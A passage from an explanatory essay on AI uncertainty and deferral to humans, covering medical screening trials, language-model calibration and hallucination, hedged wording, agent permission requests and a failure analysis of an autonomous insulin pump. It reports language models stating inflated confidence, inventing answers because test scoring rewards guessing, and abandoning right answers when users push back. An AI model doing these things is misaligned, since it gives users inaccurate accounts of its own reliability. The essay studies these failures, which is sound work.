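When its confidence is too low, the software makes unnecessary referrals instead. If it assigns 85% confidence to another 1,000 photographs but is right on 97% of them, it refers them all at a cost of 1,000, when answering them would have cost 300.

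When a system's stated confidence is consistently wrong, developers can compare it with actual results on a sample and adjust the numbers. But a clinic that buys another camera or leaves the ceiling lights on may need its own correction, and a small clinic can't easily spare the effort to collect the specialist grades this requires.

Good calibration on average may not be enough. Suppose the software is right on 99% of photographs taken in well-lit rooms and 81% of those taken in dark ones, with equal numbers of each. If it reports 90% confidence for every photograph, that figure is correct on average. But under the 10% rule, every photograph then sits exactly at the threshold, although the software clearly should answer the well-lit ones and refer the dark ones.

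### Learning to defer

Whether a system should refer a case depends on both how uncertain the system is and whether the person who receives the case will do any better. A method called learning to defer estimates both. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains two components from examples that include the expert's past decisions. A classifier gives an answer, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that answer or pass the case on.

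For an input x, let a(x) be the probability that the classifier is right and h(x) the probability that the human expert is right. If the cost of asking the expert is c, as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system should defer when

h(x) − c > a(x)

With a perfect expert and c = 0.1, this becomes the earlier 10% rule. With an imperfect expert, the two rules can disagree. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about a faint spot on a retina, and ophthalmologists are right about such spots 65% of the time. Chow's rule, assuming a perfect expert, would refer the patient, but learning to defer would keep the software's answer. A designer might reasonably want a third option, such as a different test, since neither answer is reliable.

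The classifier that works best in a team with doctors may be less accurate on its own than another. Suppose doctors are 98% accurate on one kind of image and 70% accurate on a second kind, and each kind makes up half of all images. A model that is 90% accurate on both kinds is better on its own than one that is 60% accurate on the first kind and 95% on the second, which averages 77.5%. But if each image goes to whichever of the doctor or the model reads its kind better, a team with the first model is right 94% of the time and a team with the second 96.5%. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) analyse this advantage mathematically and design ways to learn such systems from as few human decisions as possible, since the systems are meant to save expert time.

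The second model is risky because it depends heavily on the routing. If a clinic loses its connection to the doctors and uses the model alone, accuracy falls to 77.5%, well below the 90% that the ordinary model would have given.

An early medical example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023. It works alongside an existing diagnostic model and doesn't need the images. It uses the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis from past cases to learn which score ranges clinicians handle better than the model. When a new score falls in one of those ranges, CoDoC passes the case to a clinician. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as improving specificity while requiring fewer human reads than workflows without AI.

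On British breast-screening data, Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% with three of five commercial models. These were simulations on old cases, using opinions that clinicians had given during ordinary work. The results therefore assume that clinicians would read the same images equally well if the software had already removed most of the others.

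*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third choice. Besides answering alone or passing the case to a doctor, the system can pass it on with the model's suggestion. In the paper's tests, this did better than ordinary learning to defer, doctors alone, software alone, and doctors who always received suggestions. The paper describes itself as the first work on learning to defer with real medical images and human readings. That is hard to reconcile with CoDoC, unless "learning to defer" covers only systems that learn from the image itself.

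The ability to withhold a suggestion is valuable because a wrong one can mislead a doctor who would otherwise have been right. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced readers chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. When software defers a case because its confidence is low, its best guess is more likely than usual to be wrong, so displaying that guess prominently is a poor choice. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes a system that instead gives the clinician a text with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. That may reduce the influence of a single answer, but it takes longer to read.

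### Breast screening with one reader or two

Uncertainty is easier to act on in breast screening, because two radiologists already read every mammogram in much of Europe. Software can select which images need both readers, and no woman has to travel because the software's result is uncertain.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested this by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

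| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first results appeared in full in 2025 and the last row in January 2026. With AI, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't automatically good, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, because a rise would suggest that radiologists were missing dangerous tumours. These were 12% rarer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% rarer to 18% more common. The trial therefore gives good evidence that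 the AI workflow was not much worse in this respect, but only weak evidence that it was better.

It also can't separate the benefit of dividing the readings from the benefit of the marks. A hospital that used the score only to save staff, without showing radiologists anything, might get the saving but not detect the extra cancers. The count of readings probably overstates the time saved, because a mammogram with a high score is likely to take longer to read than an ordinary one.

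A German study called PRAIM used software that abstains more openly. It labelled examinations as normal when it was confident, warned the radiologist if they had cleared one it rated highly suspicious, and left the others without a label. The study, which Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not remove.

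In Britain, two studies by Google, Imperial College London and the National Health Service appeared in March 2026. Hassidim and Chou report that an experimental system identified 25% of the cancers that screening had missed and symptoms later revealed. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, a newsletter article, reports that in the second study the system had higher sensitivity than the first human reader and lower specificity, though the difference in specificity was not statistically significant. The researchers checked the women's outcomes after three months, which is too soon to reveal most of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

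### Do clinicians stay accurate on the hard cases?

In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so neither study tested what happens when clinicians receive only the cases that software can't settle. CoDoC's simulated savings would require that arrangement. The evidence on it comes from other settings and is mixed.

Clinicians tend to miss less disease when it is more common among the cases they read. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed this in 2013 by slipping a set of mammograms with known results into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases were cancers. Doubtful cases include a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, so people reading only those cases should miss a smaller share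 of the cancers, though they may also raise more false alarms. Anyone who still has to read the remaining cases, where cancer is even rarer, would tend to miss a larger share.

Cases that are hard for the software are also hard for people. If a radiologist is right on 97% of the easiest 90% of images and 77% of the rest, her overall accuracy is 95%. When the software defers only the hardest 10%, her accuracy on the deferred images will be 77%, even though she reads as well as before. Learning to defer can allow for this because it estimates human accuracy case by case, but those estimates come from before the software changed the work.

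Skill may then fade, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths called adenomas. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors had also been using AI as an aid and were not limited to difficult cases. The drop is still a warning for any service that relies on its clinicians to take over when the software declines.

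Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies here too, because trainees lose most of their practice in recognising a normal breast when software filters out thousands of normal mammograms.

A hospital can guard against this by mixing routine cases, and some with known answers, into the cases the software defers. The routine cases keep readers in practice, and the known ones show whether their accuracy is changing. If a radiologist finds 90 of 100 known cancers, the 95% confidence interval for their true sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%, so detecting a small decline would take several hundred known cases for each reader. Those readings would take up some of the time the software was bought to save.

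## Language-model assistants: telling users when an answer may be wrong

The software in the Thai eye clinics rejected more than a fifth of the photographs it received. Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have tended to fail in the opposite way, by giving a plausible answer when they should have declined. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

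Language-model assistants can give wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations. These read like correct answers and come without a warning, so they are silent failures. To warn users, a designer needs a signal that tracks how likely an answer is to be right, and a way of showing it that leads people to make better decisions.

### Three sources of a confidence signal

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word, or part of a word, and then choosing one. A developer can use these probabilities as a confidence signal. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a program takes the probability of each answer letter and rescales the four so that they add up to 100%. If A has 70%, B 10%, C and D 5% each, and all other words together 10%, the confidence in A is 70/90, or about 78%.

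Confidence is harder to measure when the model answers in free text, because it divides its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital", which all mean the same thing. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". Companies don't always let outside developers see these probabilities, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out.

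A developer who can see only the model's answers can still check how well repeated answers agree. The developer asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often the most common answer appears. This takes many times as much computation as asking once. The simplest signal to obtain is the model's own statement of confidence, such as "90% confident", which any user can request. But the model generates that number as it generates other text, and may produce an inaccurate one as fluently as it produces a wrong date.

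*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model is likely to be right when it gives the same answer repeatedly. It used data from 53 students, who put each of their questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. In 77% of cases on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but reached that level of agreement less often, and when it did, it was wrong 36% of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but a smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 showed similar overconfidence.

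Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals random errors but not errors it learned from its training text, because it repeats those every time. Asking a different company's model may not reveal them either, since Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

Stated confidence varies greatly between models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and 2026. They scored each answer as

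(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the models did worse than the guesser.

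That comparison is a little unfair to the five, because the Brier score also depends on how often a model is right. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. But no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence was unreliable, given its score of 0.367.

A newer model isn't necessarily better at indicating when its answer may be wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Its stated confidence was at least 90% for nearly all answers, so a program that sent answers below 90% to a person for review would send almost none. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence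 was buried.

None of the three signals is best everywhere. Ding compared them on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with being right was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "true", but with so few questions the differences could easily be due to chance. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that their word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better. When models forecast real events in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), their stated probabilities were more accurate than agreement among ten runs, which can only give a probability in steps of 10%. Developers therefore have to test the signals on the model and the kind of question their product will use.

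Training can make the signals better or worse. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration can deteriorate after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested extra training aimed at calibration. It combined agreement with stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The training reduced this gap from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on the kinds of question used in training and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other kinds. Confidence remained much less reliable on unfamiliar questions, where users need it most.

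Many users test an answer by replying "Are you sure?" or by telling the assistant it is wrong. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated somewhat higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but was extremely prone to changing its answer when a user contradicted it. If such a model changes its answer after a challenge, that is weak evidence that the original was wrong.

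### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

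In the second stage, developers refine the model and could teach it to reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average even when the chance of being right is only 1%.

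If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and abstaining is better. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A model whose chance of being right is c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. This is the cost rule from the eye clinics with points in place of harm. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

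Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing an invented detail. They want the main tests' instructions to state a penalty for wrong answers and a confidence threshold for answering. They think adding separate tests for hallucination would achieve less, because developers would still compete on the main ones.

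OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models when it announced the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, answered 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, answered 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. Ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, puts the older model ahead by two points per 100 questions. If each wrong answer also loses three points, the older model scores −201 and the newer one −56.

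### Do models decline when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a wider range of reasons for declining to answer, including questions that lack necessary information, rest on a false assumption or have no agreed answer. Leading models of the time struggled on most of its question sets, and larger models did no better. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining. Carefully written standing instructions from the developer, known as a system prompt, helped somewhat. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signals inside reasoning models that a problem had no solution, even when the models went on to give one. This is encouraging for designers because using an existing signal is easier than creating one.

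These tests cover models that newer ones have replaced. In ConfidenceBench, a quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models of 2026 usually chose an option and stated a confidence of 25%, the correct figure for a guess among four. They were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. The Claude and Gemini 3 models almost never refused to answer. But the test required a probability with every answer, and an assistant that expresses doubt when required to may still leave it out of an ordinary reply.

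How much test scoring contributes to hallucinations is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues offer proofs and a survey of tests, but no experiment in which changing the scores reduced hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that scoring encourages guessing, but identifies two other causes, training that rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct and the use of other models as judges. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people prefer answers that sound certain, and developers train models on such preferences. Even if every test changed, a company could still have a commercial reason to make its assistant sound certain.

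A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is roughly right. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol took a test with a 90% threshold and answered every question because its stated confidence was 98%. If 82% of its answers were right, it would average 0.82 − 0.18 × 9 = −0.8 points per question, worse than if it had declined them all. Using the penalty in training might make the model's confidence more accurate, but stating it in the instructions might change little.

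Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography may contain thirty true statements and one false one, and declining to write it would be unhelpful. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, the assistant should ask which kind, but a score with only those three categories has none for a clarifying question.

### What users conclude from an answer

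A reliable signal that an answer may be wrong helps users only if it reaches them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its word probabilities.

The researchers then compared how well the models' word probabilities and the participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, confidence based on the word probabilities was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

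Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest replies, which gave only an answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", had about nine. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may write explanations that reveal more about whether an answer is right. But the finding about length concerns readers, who probably haven't changed as much.

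Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" on doubtful answers and "I am sure" on strong ones. People's estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not. They lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. When they rejected its answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

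### "I'm not sure, but"

In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let all of them search the internet. Most also had help from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on only four of the questions. For some participants, the system began some of its answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems" or the more impersonal "It's unclear, but it seems".

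| Result | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with "It's unclear, but" | AI with "I'm not sure, but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

Hedging with "I'm not sure, but" made people less willing to rely on the system and improved their decisions. Hedging with "It's unclear, but" had no statistically significant effects compared with the system that never hedged. People without any AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

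A hedge can also make people reject a right answer. When the AI was right, adding "I'm not sure, but" reduced the share of people who answered correctly from 92.2% to 89.2%, a drop of 3.0 points. When the AI was wrong, the phrase raised the share from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. On these figures, the hedge improves decisions on average only if the AI's answer has more than a 3.0/(3.0 + 8.4), or 26%, chance of being wrong. For "It's unclear, but", which lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when the AI was wrong, the threshold is about 43%. These numbers are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they suggest that an assistant that is usually right would do harm by hedging every answer.

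Small changes in how an assistant words its confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer who lets a model choose its own phrases may unintentionally send users quite different signals.

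For the later study *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges about a jigsaw-like puzzle and judged whether one of the partners had placed a piece correctly. After plain messages, they rated right and wrong placements equally highly. After hedged messages, they rated right placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones on a 100-point scale, about the same difference as when they could see the board. In an additional, exploratory group, the model apparently supplied the hedges itself. These "self-hedged" messages sounded just as unsure, but the difference was only 8.8 points. People trusted both kinds of hedged message less than the plain ones, but the self-hedged messages helped them much less in deciding which placements to doubt.

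Explaining the reasons for doubt may add little to a warning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were slightly less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low, whether or not it explained its uncertainty. A warm tone can also undermine a warning. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. Some participants checked every answer, so a warning would have been redundant for them. Others checked none and might have ignored it.

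### A disclaimer or a warning about one claim

Most assistants display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users choose which answers to check. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a user has time to check 10, checking 10 at random will find one error on average. If the assistant marks 15 answers as doubtful and 7 of those are wrong, checking 10 of the marked answers at random will find between four and five errors on average.

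The marks may also lead users to check the 85 unmarked answers less than they would have without any marks, and three of those answers are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gives some reason for concern. In its experiment, people saw uncertainty marked on single words, on relations between parts of an answer, or on the whole answer. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. A warning about the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

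Marking uncertainty on single words is probably too fine-grained. A model may give a word a low probability only because several synonyms would also fit, and a reader can't tell that apart from doubt about a fact. It is better to mark a whole claim, such as "the maximum dose is 4 grams a day", because a person can look it up.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The experiment compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson, who ran it, found that the measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Making people more cautious about everything is fairly easy, but it also makes them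 reject good answers.

A warning is likely to be more useful if it tells the user what to do, as in "I found no source for this dose. Check the leaflet." Links to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also raise trust when the source only weakly supports the claim. In its guidance for designers, Microsoft recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

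### When an assistant should stop and ask

Many assistants now act as agents, which means they carry out tasks such as editing files, sending messages or buying things, as well as answering questions. A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone sees it.

Whether an agent should ask the user depends on how likely it is to have misunderstood, how much harm a mistake would do, and how easily the user could reverse it. An agent told to "clear out the old drafts" could move them to a folder called "old" without asking. It should ask before deleting the only copies, even if it has probably picked the right files. It shouldn't ask about anything it can look up, such as the date of the last edit. When a task needs access that the user hasn't given, the agent should stop and report this, because the user may have withheld the access on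 purpose.

Agents sometimes stop to ask users for clarification, at least in programming. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, did this more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and a count of pauses doesn't show whether the agent paused at the right moments.

Asking users questions also changes how they treat the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

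| Result | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who answered questions accepted more plans, both correct and flawed. They accepted correct plans 24 percentage points more often than flawed ones, compared with 22 points for the others, so they were hardly any better at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the plans now matched their preferences and needed fewer changes. But people also felt less need to double-check the plans.

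People were most easily misled about subjects the assistant had asked about. For the lock, it might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it, then follow their choice but miss their one-week deadline. People accepted 60% of the plans with errors like this, and 43% of those with an error about something the assistant had not asked about. They apparently assumed that because the assistant had asked about installation, it had dealt with it. An assistant could counter this by listing the user's fixed requirements beside the plan, each with the detail meant to meet it. The user would then see "within a week" next to a delivery date three weeks away.

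### How approval becomes a routine click

A request for approval differs from a clarifying question in that the agent has already chosen an action and the user only has to click. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably for harmless steps, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but they do learn from such requests that the answer is nearly always yes. If one request in 500 is harmful and a user sees 50 a day, a harmful one appears about once every two working weeks. The radiologists described earlier missed more cancers when cancer was rare, even though they were looking for it.

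Users also turn off the requests. According to Anthropic's February report, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so at least some of them had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Bainbridge's doubts about how long people can watch a process that rarely goes wrong also apply to these users.

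One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often, but it must then be safe without those approvals. One way to do this is to confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can change only certain files and reach only certain websites. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Like other limits on a system's operating domain, a sandbox covers only the dangers its designers thought of. An agent can also keep copies of whatever it changes, so that the user can undo a mistake instead of having to prevent it.

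The remaining requests should describe consequences, because most people learn very little from "Allow this command?" followed by a line of code. "Permanently delete 214 files from the shared folder? There is no backup" gives them a reason to stop. Unlike the prompt to the remote worker in Austin, it also shows what depends on the answer. The agent should do nothing irreversible if nobody replies. Someone running ten agents at once can fall behind on requests, as Waymo's remote staff did, and may clear the backlog by approving everything.

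## An infusion pump in intensive care: listing failures before the system is built

Most of the failures described so far were discovered only after a system was in use. A design team can also look for failures earlier, while the design is still easy to change. Researchers at the University of York did this for infusion pumps, machines that push a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Their example is an imagined intensive care pump that would choose a patient's insulin doses by itself.

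### The pump and the nurse's new job

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, whether or not they have diabetes, and many receive insulin through a drip. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which usually causes harm slowly. Too much can, within an hour or two, lower it enough to cause seizures or brain damage. A sedated patient can't report feeling shaky or confused, so staff depend on blood tests to detect low blood sugar.

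With ordinary pumps, a nurse adjusts the dose every hour. Medical Xpress (2021) explains that the patient's record and the pump don't exchange data, so the nurse has to look up the blood sugar before setting the pump. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University connected the two through software that selected the dose, and had 20 nurses try it on simulated patients. They concluded that such software could make insulin infusion safer and more efficient. Most American hospitals would first have to link their pumps to patient records, which only 9 to 15% have done, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026).

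According to the University of York's *optimising human and machine*, the conventional way to build the pump would be to train it on historical data about which doses patients needed. But the pump would have to work on a fast-moving ward, alongside people whose work the data may not describe.

The nurse would no longer set each dose. In the University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, clinicians become users and supervisors of the pump. They still load the syringe, but they must also recognise when the pump is going wrong or when the patient's condition has moved outside the pump's operating domain. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, add that automation in intensive care could draw nurses away from the bedside. A nurse who comes every hour to change a dose also sees whether the patient is sweating or the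 feeding tube has come loose.

York's guidance works through four human-factors problems, including handover. In its handover example, the patient's blood sugar doesn't respond to insulin as expected, and the pump predicts that it will lose control. It puts an alert on the patient's record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can see the reason, the doses so far and the pump's forecast, which is far more information than the pilots of flight 447 got. The nurse also has time to read it, because blood sugar changes over minutes rather than seconds. The prediction is the difficult part, because the pump won't alert the nurse if it fails to predict that it will lose control.

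Nurses also depart from procedure for good reasons, a practice York calls performance variability. Suppose a patient needs insulin and nobody has prescribed it. The nurse finds the doctor, who gives a spoken order and writes it down later. A pump that always required an electronic order would delay treatment, so York's version lets the nurse override this requirement and then reminds the doctor to complete the order.

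York's example of automation bias concerns a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has managed such patients well before but misses the need this time. York proposes that the pump explain its decision and that the hospital train nurses in how the pump can go wrong, so that the nurse spots the discrepancy. The training could help, but the explanation may not, because it can only list what the pump took into account and the error lies in something the pump left out.

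In the last example, which concerns supervision, the pump calculates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different dosing scale and a 30% chance that the present one is right. It changes the scale and displays an "uncertainty marker". Whether that is sensible depends on whether the new scale raises or lowers the dose. If the pump wrongly lowers the dose, the patient's blood sugar stays high until the next test, but if it wrongly raises the dose, the patient may be in danger by then. A designer could let the pump lower doses by itself but require a nurse's agreement before it raises one on 70% confidence. The marker should also include an instruction for the nurse, such as to take another blood sample in half an hour.

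### Five ways the pump could fail

Engineers have a standard method for this, called failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. The US military wrote down a procedure for it in 1949. A team goes through the design part by part and records how each part could fail, what would follow and what to do about it. The rows below are invented examples for York's pump.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the patient | How anyone would notice | Design response |
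|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose from stale data | The link to the patient's record drops, and the pump keeps using the last reading | Insulin continues at a high dose while blood sugar falls | A nurse compares the time of the reading with the clock | Readings expire; the pump then drops to a preset dose and asks for a new sample |
| Nobody takes over at shift change | The pump alerts the nurse who is leaving, and each nurse assumes the other has responded | Nobody corrects the dose for an hour or more | The next blood test is abnormal | The request stays open until a named nurse accepts it, and goes to the nurse in charge after five minutes |
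| An alarm nobody can interpret | Engineers wrote "Control limit 47" for their own fault log | The nurse silences the alarm, or switches off insulin that the patient needs | Everyone hears the alarm, but nobody knows what is wrong | The message gives the problem, the current dose and the first action; nurses test the wording |
| Insulin continues after feeding stops | Staff disconnect the feeding tube for a scan, and the pump has no data on feeding | Blood sugar falls quickly | The next blood test is low | The feeding pump sends its status, and the insulin dose drops when feeding stops |
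| Overdose from a contaminated sample | Staff draw blood through a line that contains sugar solution, so the reading is too high | The pump gives insulin that the patient doesn't need | The reading doesn't fit the earlier ones | The pump holds the dose and asks for a sample from another site |

Writing out a row forces the team to settle details. For the stale reading, it has to decide how long a reading remains valid. Let G be the last reading, L the lowest acceptable blood sugar and r the fastest rate at which it is likely to fall. The reading is safe to use for at most

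t = (G − L) / r

If L is 5 mmol/L and r is 3.5 mmol/L per hour, a reading of 12 stays valid for two hours, but a reading of 7 stays valid for only 34 minutes. A single expiry time of one hour would therefore be too long for the patients nearest to danger. The team might not have noticed this if it had only written "check for old data" in a specification.

The second and third rows concern people and wording, so an engineer who analysed only the pump's components would miss both. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, a summary of the pump project, recommends analysing hazards across the whole clinical pathway. Teams often don't do this. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 York-supported projects on autonomous systems and found that only one, about ambulance calls, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system.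 It seems the pump project should have counted too, because it used a method for tracing how ordinary variations in people's work combine.

### Scoring the rows

A team can't fix everything at once, so it usually gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10: severity, likelihood and detectability. A high detectability score means that people are *unlikely* to notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, then works down the list from the highest.

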